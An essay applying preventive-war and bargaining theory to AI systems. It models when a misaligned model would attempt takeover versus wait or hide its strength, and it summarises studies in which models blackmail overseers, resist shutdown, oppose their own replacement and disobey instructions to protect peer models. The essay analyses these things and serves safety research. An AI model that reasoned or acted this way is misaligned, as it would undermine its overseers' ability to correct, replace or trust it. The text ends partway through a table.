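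A successor in its first months may still be gaining customers, tools and permissions, and its makers may trust it with more important work over time. The table's comparison assumes that both models are misaligned and that neither has yet been able to take control.

| Condition | Leading model about to be overtaken | Successor still gaining |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | Not met: ahead of other models, but much weaker than people and their institutions | Not met: odds may be somewhat better, and waiting improves them |
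| Polarity | High bar, and people may be able to use the successor against it | High bar, but the older model is a less useful defence against it |
| Depth | Largely met, unless preservation or continued service counts for a lot | Not met until its own replacement is in sight |
| Inevitability | Met for losing the lead, less so for retirement | Not met while it expects to gain |
| Lack of milder remedies | Not met at present odds | Not met: it can wait as well as bargain |

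The leading model fits the theory better because of what it expects in the future. Suppose that both models have a 20 per cent chance of winning today and a share of 0.1. The leading model expects nothing in the second period, so it strikes at any chance above 15 per cent. The successor expects its chance to rise to 50 per cent. Striking today is worth 2 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the successor. Waiting brings it 0.1 today and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from a strike in the second period, which totals 0.5. The leading model therefore attacks and the successor waits, even though they are equally strong today. If their chance today were 5 per cent, neither would attack.

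Copeland's objection to power transition theory also applies to AI models. Organski's theory would imply watching the successor as it caught up with the leading model, but matching an older model does little to improve its odds against people. A successor would also gain by staying cooperative, since an early sign of hostility could lose it the trust and access it was acquiring. Its good behaviour during this time would therefore be weak evidence about its goals.

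The successor benefits from waiting only while it is rising, and Gemini 4 Carbon's rise was very short. A new model may learn before or soon after its release that its laboratory is training a stronger one. If the laboratory has a probability *z* of replacing the successor before the second period, waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.4(1 − *z*). Once *z* exceeds 75 per cent, the successor would do better to strike today, even though its power is still growing.

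A model in training may face a similar choice. Its abilities are increasing, but further training could change its goals, so it might expect waiting to hurt its present goals. Writers who worry about early takeover attempts often have this situation in mind. A state that expects to peak soon is in a similar position.

Each model is therefore a successor first and the leading model later. It has reason to wait while it is gaining power, and less reason once it expects to be replaced. Later models are also more capable when they face replacement. Suppose the best odds of winning a fight are 0.05, 0.5, 5 and 50 per cent for four leading models in a row. Each has a share of 0.5 and expects nothing after retirement, so each needs odds above 35 per cent to fight, and only the fourth has them. People who had seen three misaligned models retire peacefully would have little evidence about what the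 fourth would do.

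## The case that humanity is the declining power and AI the rising one

Each AI model declines relative to its successor, but AI systems as a group keep gaining power relative to humanity. Goldstein therefore treats humanity as the declining power. He argues that the bargaining model's two main causes of war, disagreement about the odds of winning and promises that can't be trusted, would be unusually severe between people and AI.

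Disagreement about the odds is likely because humans and AI systems have never fought a war, and a test score doesn't translate into a chance of winning one. Goldstein also expects many people to assume that AI systems will always be docile. Those people would see no need to bargain, because they would put humanity's chance of winning at 100 per cent.

A conflict could also be hard to limit. States at war sometimes spare each other's civilians or stop at a coastline, because each has something similar to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or territory, and their data centres may be in human cities.

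### Three reasons to expect a power shift

Goldstein's first reason for expecting AI systems to keep getting stronger is scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power. A model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, falls by a predictable proportion with each tenfold increase in these inputs. The pattern has held over many orders of magnitude, which gives developers a financial reason to keep training larger models.

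On some tasks, models also scored close to zero until their training passed a certain scale, and then improved sharply. Part of such a jump can come from how the test is scored, since a model that gets nine steps out of ten right may still fail the whole task. But a conflict could be all-or-nothing in the same way, so a small gain in ability might change the odds of winning a lot.

The third reason is self-improvement. If AI systems help design better ones, which then do the same work faster, their abilities could grow exponentially.

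Sudden abilities and self-improvement matter most in the bargaining model, because two sides can usually negotiate as power shifts gradually. Scaling laws alone would produce a steadier shift that people could predict.

### Bargains that would themselves shift power

People and AI systems might try to settle their differences with a deal about power, which would change the odds in any later dispute. Goldstein considers deals over an off-switch, which people would want for safety and a misaligned system would want to avoid, and over a right to self-improvement, which the system would want and people would fear.

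Suppose an AI system has a 30 per cent chance of winning a conflict with humanity, and an off-switch would cut this to 5 per cent. People might offer the system a generous share of computing power in return for accepting the switch. Once the switch worked, they could take most of that share back, because the system could no longer expect to gain much by fighting. A right to self-improvement creates the opposite problem, because a system that had promised to stay peaceful could raise its odds to 60 per cent and then demand new terms.

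Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, since even limited self-improvement is a limited shift in power. This may be too pessimistic, because Fearon's work on territory suggests that small transfers are often safe when each changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. The two sides might therefore agree on self-improvement in small, monitored steps. Chadefaux's bargains over the sources of power work best when what a side gives up is useful only for fighting. Accepting an off-switch comes fairly close to this, because a system with one can still do all its ordinary work. Accepting a limit on intelligence is a bigger sacrifice, since intelligence is useful for almost everything.

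To address the causes of conflict he identifies, Goldstein proposes better tests, research into how models work internally and war games, which could help both sides agree on their odds in a conflict. He also proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and preventing AI systems from improving AI systems, which would reduce the power shift. Finally, he suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect and a conflict would be easier to limit. This could backfire, because a secure territory would also strengthen the rising side.

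### Giving AI systems a stake in peace

Goldstein develops another remedy, trade, with the law professor Peter Salib in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026). They start from current law, under which companies own their AI systems and may retrain or delete them. They model people and AI systems as two players who can each attack or hold back, using illustrative payoffs. An attack by people includes shutting a system down or changing its goals.

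| What happens | People get | AI systems get |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Only people attack | 5,000 | 0 |
| Only AI systems attack | 0 | 5,000 |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and each gets 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein think a right against deletion would be a fragile solution. Suppose people stop deleting AI systems but still make them work mainly for human purposes. The systems will obey only if they get more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and people will prefer this arrangement to leaving the systems alone only if they keep more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met when there is 5,000 to share, but not when there is 3,999. People also give something up by honouring the right,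 so AI systems would have reason to doubt that people will keep honouring it, especially if people feared the systems' growing power.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. No court could enforce a promise not to overthrow humanity, since an AI that broke the promise and won could abolish the court, but courts can enforce thousands of small contracts. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack.

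This gives both sides a reason for peace but doesn't guarantee it, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights early, as a costly signal that they mean to cooperate.

They also say that impatience would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but that is true only of mild impatience. A side that valued each exchange 0.1 per cent less than the one before could get no more than 3,000 from trade, however long it lasted.

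Copeland's work on trade suggests a related difficulty, because it holds that expected trade matters more to peace than present trade does. An AI system that thought people would soon have nothing useful to sell would have little reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein reply that even a system better than people at everything would have limited time and computing power, so it could gain by leaving less valuable work to people. They accept that this argument fails if the system has no such limits, or if it needs the energy that keeps people alive.

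The most serious objection Salib and Goldstein discuss is that rights could help AI systems gather the money, computing power and influence to win a later conflict. People might have had some chance against the earlier system but have none against the later one, which is the reasoning behind preventive war. Salib and Goldstein would therefore withhold rights to self-improvement, unrestricted copying and full privacy. They would also forbid AI systems from increasing their own capabilities without human oversight and punish violations severely.

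These rules could slow the shift in power, but people can enforce them only while they have the upper hand. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids the problem of shifting power because both sides gain from trading. Powell's condition implies only that it would take a larger shift to cause war, because trade gives both sides more to lose from fighting. A large enough shift could still cause one.

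### What Copeland's theory predicts people will do

Goldstein doesn't use Copeland's theory, so applying its conditions to humanity is an inference. Humanity now meets the condition of superiority. Salib and Goldstein consider current AI systems weak enough for people to control reliably. The unreleased models in Mills's report suggest this control is becoming less secure.

The decline could also be very deep, since people could permanently lose control of their future. They might have little to fear from AI systems that shared their goals, but they can't be sure that later systems will share them. Even if one model proved trustworthy, a successor trained differently might not be.

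Humanity's decline is less clearly inevitable. Germany couldn't stop Russia's population from growing, whereas people build AI systems and pay for the chips they run on, so humanity as a whole could halt its decline. But no single company or country could do so, because its competitors would carry on, and each may therefore regard the decline as inevitable.

Copeland's theory therefore predicts that people would first try testing, monitoring, slower development and limits on what AI systems may do. If these failed and the systems kept gaining power, it would predict tougher measures, such as shutting down whole classes of systems or destroying data centres.

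A state that starts a major war risks destruction, while people who switched off today's AI systems would mainly lose the benefits of using them. Levy's point about very strong states applies here, because people are strong enough to wait and see how far AI develops. The danger is that a shutdown would be safest when it seemed least necessary, and might no longer work by the time most people expected a deep decline.

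### Whether an AI system would strike first

A misaligned AI system that expected people to act against it could accept limits to reassure them, or hide its strength until it was safe. Goldstein notes that a rising power may also foresee a preventive attack and strike first.

This simple calculation uses invented figures. Suppose the system cares only about whether it eventually wins, and its chance of winning will rise to 50 per cent if people leave it alone. The table shows how likely the system must think people are to take a measure against it before striking first gives it better odds than waiting.

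| What it expects people to do | If its chance now is 10% | If its chance now is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Shut it down permanently | More than 80% likely | More than 20% likely |
| Add an off-switch that cuts its chance to 2% | More than 83% likely | More than 21% likely |
| Freeze its power at the present level | Never | Never |

A weak system should wait unless it is almost certain that people will shut it down. A strong one has much less to gain by waiting, so even a moderate risk of shutdown could make it strike. But a freeze gives neither system a reason to strike, because its odds of success would be no worse later than now. In this example, capping a system's power is less provocative than reducing it. This result would weaken if surprise gave the first attacker a large advantage, or if the system saw a freeze as a step towards shutdown.

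So preventive measures can revive the rising challenger's motive to move first. Organski's challenger attacks because it dislikes the existing order. An AI system with no rights or property might well dislike that order too, but dislike alone would not explain why it didn't wait until it was stronger. It would move early because it feared what the declining side was about to do, which is closer to Copeland's account than to Organski's.

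While AI systems are weak, hiding strength is probably a greater problem than exaggerating it. States often exaggerate their strength to get better terms, but an AI system that fears restriction has reason to seem weaker and friendlier than it is. People who knew this might distrust even a harmless system, much as a suspicious government may attack a rival that isn't arming. Better monitoring would help with both the hiding and the mistaken distrust, which is one reason Salib and Goldstein oppose full privacy for AI systems.

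### What slower development would change

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed several of the milder measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that developers should slow down. He wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies, along with limits on AI self-improvement and on the overall pace of development.

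Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic said it wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier to research better ones.

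Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues while the training run is delayed.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of very rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three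 and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the wait covered every improvement from January 2027. All these figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

In the bargaining model, slower development helps by dividing a large shift in power into smaller steps. Suppose AI systems' chance of winning a conflict will rise from 5 to 55 per cent over two years, and the two sides can revise their bargain every six months, so that each step is 12.5 percentage points. If a conflict would destroy a tenth of what they are dividing, Powell's threshold is about 11 points, and people would have reason to attack. Extending the rise by three days would barely change the size of each step, but extending it to five years would reduce each step to 5 points, and the two sides could bargain instead.

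Slower development also gives people time to test models and find other remedies, which in Copeland's terms makes the milder ones more practical. But it doesn't change how far people's power will eventually fall. Only a lasting cap, such as the one Goldstein proposes, would also make the decline shallower.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether the milder measures are enough. Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, and so probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate one. Without an agreement, there is little time available, because Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

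### When the rivals are states

A country that slows its AI development alone may lose its lead to another country, which brings back the kind of rivalry between states that Copeland's theory describes. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability of states going to war over artificial general intelligence to be low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on such AI than to stop a rival from getting one.

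This fits Copeland's theory well, because a state with a monopoly would be dominant and would expect to lose its advantage, but it is only a forecast and doesn't test the theory.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry more about the states that are behind. They expect rivals to threaten any state that tries to dominate through AI with sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and hope the threat will deter such attempts. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that the threat isn't credible, because neither side could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

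### How AI can rise while each model declines

A model may care more about the rise of AI systems in general or about its own decline, depending largely on whether it expects later models to share its goals.

Suppose a misaligned leading model has a 10 per cent chance of taking control now and none after its maker replaces it, while the next generation will have a 40 per cent chance. Assume for simplicity that the model gets nothing from peace and loses nothing by failing. It should leave the attempt to its successors, as a rising power would, if it thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that they will share its goals, since 25 per cent of 40 is 10. If it thinks the chance is lower, it should act now, as a declining power would.

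With contract rights, AI systems as a group could expect an unlimited number of exchanges with people, but a single model could trade only until its retirement. Under Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, a model with 500 exchanges left could earn only 1,500 from them, less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. It would have more to gain from peace if it could keep trading after a successor overtook it, or if its property could be used for its goals after it retired.

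A cap on capabilities can have opposite effects in the two pairings. If people limited the next generation to a 20 per cent chance of taking control, they would have less to fear from AI as a group. But the leading model would then leave the attempt to its successors only if it thought they were more than 50 per cent likely to share its goals. If people also postponed its replacement, it would have less reason to hurry.

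## Whether AI models have the motives the theory assumes

Copeland assumes that states want to survive, make decisions as single actors and can't be sure what a rising rival will want later. A leading AI model would have a state's reasons for preventive action only if similar assumptions held for it. This is hard to judge, partly because it isn't clear what survival would mean for a model.

### What a model would be trying to preserve

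A great power that loses a major war may lose its territory, government and army together, so its leaders don't have to decide which of these is the state. A model's parts are easier to separate. Its developer can delete its weights, stop one running copy while others continue, or train a successor that has the same goals but different weights. Whether any of these ends the model depends on what the model treats as itself.

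Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested whether what a model takes itself to be affects its choices. They trained several versions of each of five models whose weights anyone can download, using 1,200 short questions and answers about identity. They taught one version that it was its weights, and others that they were their running process, their family of models, their goal or their preferences. They used another model to check that none of the answers expressed a wish to survive, or any other wish.

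The trained versions became more protective of whatever they had learned to identify with. Versions that identified with their weights were 45 percentage points more likely than the original models to reject a proposal to delete those weights. The corresponding increase was 52 points for versions that identified with the running process, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and only 8 for the goal. But the versions did not become more protective in general. Those that identified with their family became 17 to 35 points less likely to object to losing anything else.

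Hao and Ho also asked whether the models would approve their own shutdown and the deletion of their weights if a substitute took over the work.

| What the model had learned to call itself | Approves if an identical copy takes over | Approves if an unrelated model takes over |
|---|---|---|
| No identity training | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 74% | 18% |
| Family | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 84% | 13% |
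| Running process | 11% | 5% |

A model that identifies with its weights most resembles one of Copeland's states, because a different model can't replace it without ending it. A model that identifies with its family might not see a successor from the same laboratory as a loss. One that identifies with its running process would have little reason to worry about a decline lasting months, since the process will usually end long before a successor arrives.

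The models chose between fixed options in imagined situations, and Hao and Ho deliberately trained the identities into them. The results show how easily training could produce such a motive, but not that commercial models have it.

A model could also resist replacement without caring about itself, because staying in operation helps achieve almost any goal. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a model may have many goals, including respecting what people want, and that some of them could count against staying in operation.

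Thorstad discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley that makes the instrumental argument more precise. Under its assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running will try to prevent its shutdown. The theorem assumes that the agent cares about the results of its actions but not about whether it interfered with its own off-switch, so it might not apply to a model that disliked interfering. Thorstad also gives the example of a dog that wants to eat something it has found but drops it when asked. A model might similarly prefer to keep running until its makers ask it to stop. Copeland's states don't have makers whose requests could change their preferences.

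The instrumental motive would also disappear if a successor served the same goal equally well.

### Whether copies act together and whether a successor is a rival

Copeland treats a state as a single decision-maker, but many copies of a model can run at once. Before identity training, the models in Hao and Ho's experiment judged an identical running copy to be the same self in fewer than 1 per cent of responses. They approved copying themselves only 15 per cent of the time when the copy would not improve performance. Copies could still cooperate because of shared goals, as allied states do, but these results give no reason to assume they would act as a single decision-maker.

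In another scenario, the model had built a more capable successor and was about to be retired, though a backup would be kept. It could make the successor a continuation of itself, put it under its own authority or have it follow the operator (the person or company in charge). The original models chose to have it follow the operator 96 per cent of the time. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose a continuation 43 to 48 per cent of the time, although the operator had instructed them to build the successor. They seem to have treated the successor less as a rival than as a way to carry on. But the options did not include stopping the successor from replacing them, so the experiment could not have detected a wish to do that.

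Copeland also assumes that a declining state fears what the rising state will do to it. This is awkward to apply to AI models, because a successor usually has no say in what happens to an older model. The laboratory that made them decides when to retire the older model and whether to run it again. A model that worried about its future would therefore have more reason to ask whether it could trust the laboratory than whether it could trust its successor.

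### Retirement and preserved weights

Most declining states survive, as Britain did, but a retired model may never run again. If a model values running, staying peaceful could lead to the kind of elimination that Copeland's states risk only by losing a major war. Its decline would then be deeper than almost any state's.

Preserving a retired model's weights makes its decline less severe because the model might return. Anthropic says its promise to keep the weights avoids "irreversibly closing any doors", and on its page about retirements it says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Anthropic also acknowledges that retiring models poses risks to safety and possibly to the models' own welfare.

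In the earlier two-period example, a model with a share of 0.5 today and nothing after retirement would attempt a takeover only if its chance of winning was above 35 per cent. If it thought it had a 40 per cent chance of returning with the same share, its expected share after retirement would be 0.2, and the threshold would rise to 45 per cent.

The model would also have to believe Anthropic's promise to store its weights. Once retired, it couldn't hold Anthropic to that promise, so this is another commitment problem. The promise also covers only storing the weights, not running them. According to Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment but thinks more needs to be done.

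### Experiments that threaten a model with replacement

The best-known experiment on this subject is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published in June 2025. As Thorstad describes it, a Claude 4 model had access to fictional emails and could infer from them that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Lynch and colleagues tested sixteen models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic's summary of its later work.

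For Copeland's theory, it matters whether these models were reacting to the loss of their position or to a conflict between their assigned goal and the company's plans. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) reports that models in the study resorted to blackmail even when the replacement shared their goals. A model that cared only about its goal should have been indifferent to being replaced, so Hryszko concludes that the threat to the system itself drove the behaviour. But the models may have doubted that the replacement would pursue the goal as well as they would, or may have been continuing a story in which a threatened machine fights back.

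The models' written reasoning sometimes supports the other explanation. In an example from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), a model justified blackmail by arguing that its primary goal was to serve American interests, which it couldn't do after being decommissioned. It presented its survival as a means to that goal. However, what a model writes may not reveal what caused its choice.

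Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMI*, reran the scenarios on six open models while studying how models trust their users. Before they altered its internal workings, Qwen 3.5 27B resorted to blackmail in 76 per cent of runs when it had a stated goal and faced replacement, and equally often when the company planned only to restrict it. The other five models did so in 0 to 8 per cent of runs. If fear of replacement was the main motive, one would expect less blackmail over a restriction, unless the model saw restriction as almost as bad as replacement. But Lasnier and colleagues ran each version only 25 times, so each true rate could be anywhere from about 57 to 89 per cent, and the two rates might differ considerably.

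These rates also bear on whether copies of a model would act together. In about a quarter of runs, the same model in the same situation didn't choose blackmail. If ten copies decided independently, all ten would choose blackmail only about 6 per cent of the time. A government makes one decision about war, but separate copies of a model may decide differently by chance. Copies that could communicate might agree on a common plan, but that would need a separate test.

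Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, come closer to separating the causes. They gave ten models ordinary office work in 35 scenarios. In these, a model could discover a threat, such as a planned shutdown or a change to its goal, and an opportunity to do something harmful, such as deceiving its employer. The researchers then removed the threat, the opportunity or both. The table shows how often five of the models misbehaved.

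| Model | Threat and opportunity | Opportunity only | Threat only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.5% | 34.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3% | 31.2% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3% | 18.1% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

With neither a threat nor an opportunity, no model misbehaved in more than 1.3 per cent of runs. Adding a threat made Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehave much more often, as one would expect if it were trying to protect something. It made little difference to Grok 4.20 and did not make GPT-5.4 mini misbehave more. Much of the misbehaviour by those two models seems to have been opportunism.

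The figures combine five kinds of threat, some as mild as losing access to a useful tool. Threats to a model's operation or its goals tended to produce the most misbehaviour. But each scenario also offered a different opportunity to misbehave, so Zhang and colleagues don't claim that these threats are generally the most provocative. Models also sometimes misbehaved without showing that they fully understood the situation. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6 per cent of runs but showed complete reasoning about the threat, the opportunity and its choice in only 30 per cent. The leaders in Copeland's theory act because they expect decline, so misbehaviour without much reasoning about the threat is poor evidence of a motive like theirs.

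The models in an experiment by Gomez, which Hryszko describes, seem to behave more as Copeland's theory predicts. Giving ten models an outside channel for raising concerns reduced their overall rate of blackmail from 38.73 to 1.21 per cent, and Copeland expects a declining state to prefer a milder remedy if one is available. However, the channel may also have worked by making it clearer what the models' operators wanted. Gomez also found that two models used sensitive information as leverage even without a conflict of goals or an imminent threat, behaviour that a preventive motive can't explain.

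### Shutdown and unclear instructions

Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether models accept shutdown during a task. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would lead to their shutdown. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2 per cent.

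Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models were mainly trying to finish their task. In a similar test, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted shutdown immediately in only 7 per cent of 1,000 runs, though even a brief look around counted as a failure. It complied 84 per cent of the time when the researchers told it in advance to allow the shutdown, and every time when they made clear that shutdown mattered more than the maths.

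The researchers then told Gemini 2.5 Pro that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. It still complied with the shutdown in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 of theirs. All three also complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the task. BlueDot published a replication in which clearer instructions also ended o4-mini's resistance.

This is some of the best evidence against a general wish to avoid replacement, because the researchers raised the stakes and nothing changed. A state still wants to survive after it finishes a particular project. But 1,000 runs without resistance are compatible with a true resistance rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, and a widely used model could face the same choice many more than 1,000 times. Google DeepMind does not claim that its instructions would work everywhere, and accepts that models could have a mild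 preference for survival that this test was too noisy to detect.

A reader of the post replied that wanting to finish a task is exactly the motive to worry about. A model that recognises that shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal is already reasoning instrumentally, even if a clear instruction currently outweighs that reasoning. The reader expects such reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks, and doubts that instructions can rule out every harmful action it might suggest. One of the researchers answered that a narrow version of this motive, tied to the task at hand, was enough to explain the results, and that they did not show that training had given the model a general tendency to preserve itself.

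A model whose only goal is to finish today's task has no reason to act preventively against a successor due next year. To have such a reason, it would need a goal that lasted across tasks and beyond its own retirement, and none of these shutdown tests gave a model that kind of goal.

Thorstad adds that most of the thirteen models showed little resistance, that the task involved no serious harm and that one study can't support a broad conclusion. Grok 4's results are harder to dismiss because it often resisted after it was explicitly told to comply. But Google DeepMind compared Schlatter and colleagues' prompts with its own and found them less effective, so some of the resistance may still have come from their wording.

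### How models judge successors and other models

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice, without the option of blackmail. In each of 1,000 scenarios, a company was deciding whether to replace a deployed model with one that scored up to 5 percentage points better on average. Each of 23 models answered once as the deployed model and once as its proposed successor, with the same scores. They counted a model as biased towards self-preservation when it opposed the replacement in the first role and supported it in the second.

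More than half of the models did this in over 40 per cent of scenarios. The rate was 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4 and 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models often invented switching costs when they played the deployed model, then dismissed those costs when they played the candidate. As neutral advisers, they mostly agreed with the judgements they had made as candidates, so the bias came mainly from the deployed role.

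The bias shrank as the candidate's advantage grew. Copeland would expect the bias to increase if a larger advantage meant a deeper decline, though the deployed model faced the same replacement whatever the gap. The models look more like advocates making the best of a weak case. Each model also defended whichever role it had just received, so loyalty to an assigned role could explain much of the bias without any lasting wish to survive.

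The bias also depended on how the researchers described the successor. Calling it a fine-tuned version of the deployed model lowered one Qwen model's bias from 76.6 to 67.9 per cent. Mentioning a competitor raised it to 81.4 per cent. The fine-tuned description had a larger effect on a version of the same model that reasons before answering, lowering its bias from 33.2 to 16.7 per cent, but this result is less certain because it varied widely between runs.

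Models showed a similar preference when Migliarini and colleagues used the models' real names and published test scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Gemini 3 Pro as its replacement 89 per cent of the time but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27 per cent of the time. This suggests that if models do see successors as rivals, they do so more when the successor comes from another laboratory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any replacement, including some with lower scores, so its low bias may reflect deference as much as good judgement.

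Some models also protect other models. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all the models it tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes disobeyed instructions in order to keep another model from being shut down, though nobody had told them to protect it. They did this more often for models that had cooperated with them, at rates of up to 99 per cent, but also for some they recognised as uncooperative.

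Mentioning another model can also change how a model responds to its own shutdown. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found that GPT-4o resisted shutdown in 1 per cent of cases when no other model was mentioned and in 43 per cent when one was. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 2 to 83 per cent. A stable wish to survive wouldn't obviously depend so heavily on whether another model is mentioned.

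Fortune (2026) quotes researchers who suggest that models may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or something like "AI solidarity". Either would make a leading model less likely to treat its successor as an enemy, though solidarity could also lead models to act together against people. But in these studies, models protected a peer that faced shutdown, not their own replacement. A model might be less willing to protect another whose survival meant its own retirement.

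### The critics' case and newer models

Critics object that many of these situations are too artificial to reveal much about real behaviour. Zhang and colleagues call the 2025 blackmail scenarios highly synthetic and contrived. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team as saying the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers results vivid enough to make the risk real to them. Researchers looking for a vivid example may not have chosen a typical one, though that doesn't make the results false.

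Kutasov and colleagues think role-play was part of the cause. Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in their view it didn't teach the model how to behave when it could act on its own. They think the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text and treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story about an AI. In one test, it misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

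Hryszko's own experiment kept Gemini 2.5 Pro's goals and constraints the same and changed only how the instructions described its relationship with its users. Coercive responses fell from 41.5 to 19.0 per cent. A model carefully weighing its long-term prospects should have been less sensitive to this change in framing.

One reply is that role-play can do real damage. A model acting out a story with access to a company's email could still blackmail someone, and its operators need to prevent that whatever the cause. Zhang and colleagues also avoided urgent deadlines and let models discover threats during routine work, yet several still misbehaved often. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the behaviour is harmless, but it gives less support to Copeland's theory, because a model following a story has no particular reason to strike when its power is greatest or to hold back when its odds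 are poor.

Developers have also shown that training can change the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained a Claude model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in situations like those in their tests. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users about dilemmas they faced, worked just as well. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

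The advice conversations matter most here because they were so unlike the tests. If a model stops resorting to blackmail after being trained on conversations that advise people on their problems, the motive behind the blackmail was probably not very fixed. A laboratory that can change a model's motives this way has a remedy that none of Copeland's great powers had, since states can't retrain their leaders' wish to survive.

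According to Anthropic's summary, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but this may not show how the models would behave in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never misbehaved on the test after training on similar scenarios, but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader training. They accept that Opus 4.5 might take harmful actions in situations their tests don't cover. They chose older models for their experiments because these couldn't have read about the 2025 study. Later models may have read about it and might recognise the test.

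Progress is uneven across companies. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, misbehaviour fell from 12.5 per cent in GPT-5.4 to 4.2 per cent in GPT-5.5, and from 7.0 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.2 per cent in Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro remained at 62.1 per cent. None of these figures covers the models that led in November 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What a test of the preventive motive would have to vary

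The experiments show that some models take harmful action when they learn that their operators plan to replace them. In Copeland's terms, though, blackmail to avoid a shutdown is closer to provoking a crisis than to starting a major war. When the shutdown is due that afternoon, the blackmail also resembles preemption more than prevention. The models could win at most continued service in a fictional company, and none had a real chance of holding power.

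A high rate of misbehaviour therefore does not by itself establish a preventive motive. Researchers would need to change one feature of the model's prospects at a time and see whether its choices changed as the theory predicts. The following comparisons are inferences from Copeland's conditions.

| Feature to vary | Result that would suggest a preventive motive |
|---|---|
| Timing of the loss | The model acts while it still leads, before anyone has scheduled its shutdown |
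| What happens after retirement | It acts more often if it expects deletion than if it expects to run again |
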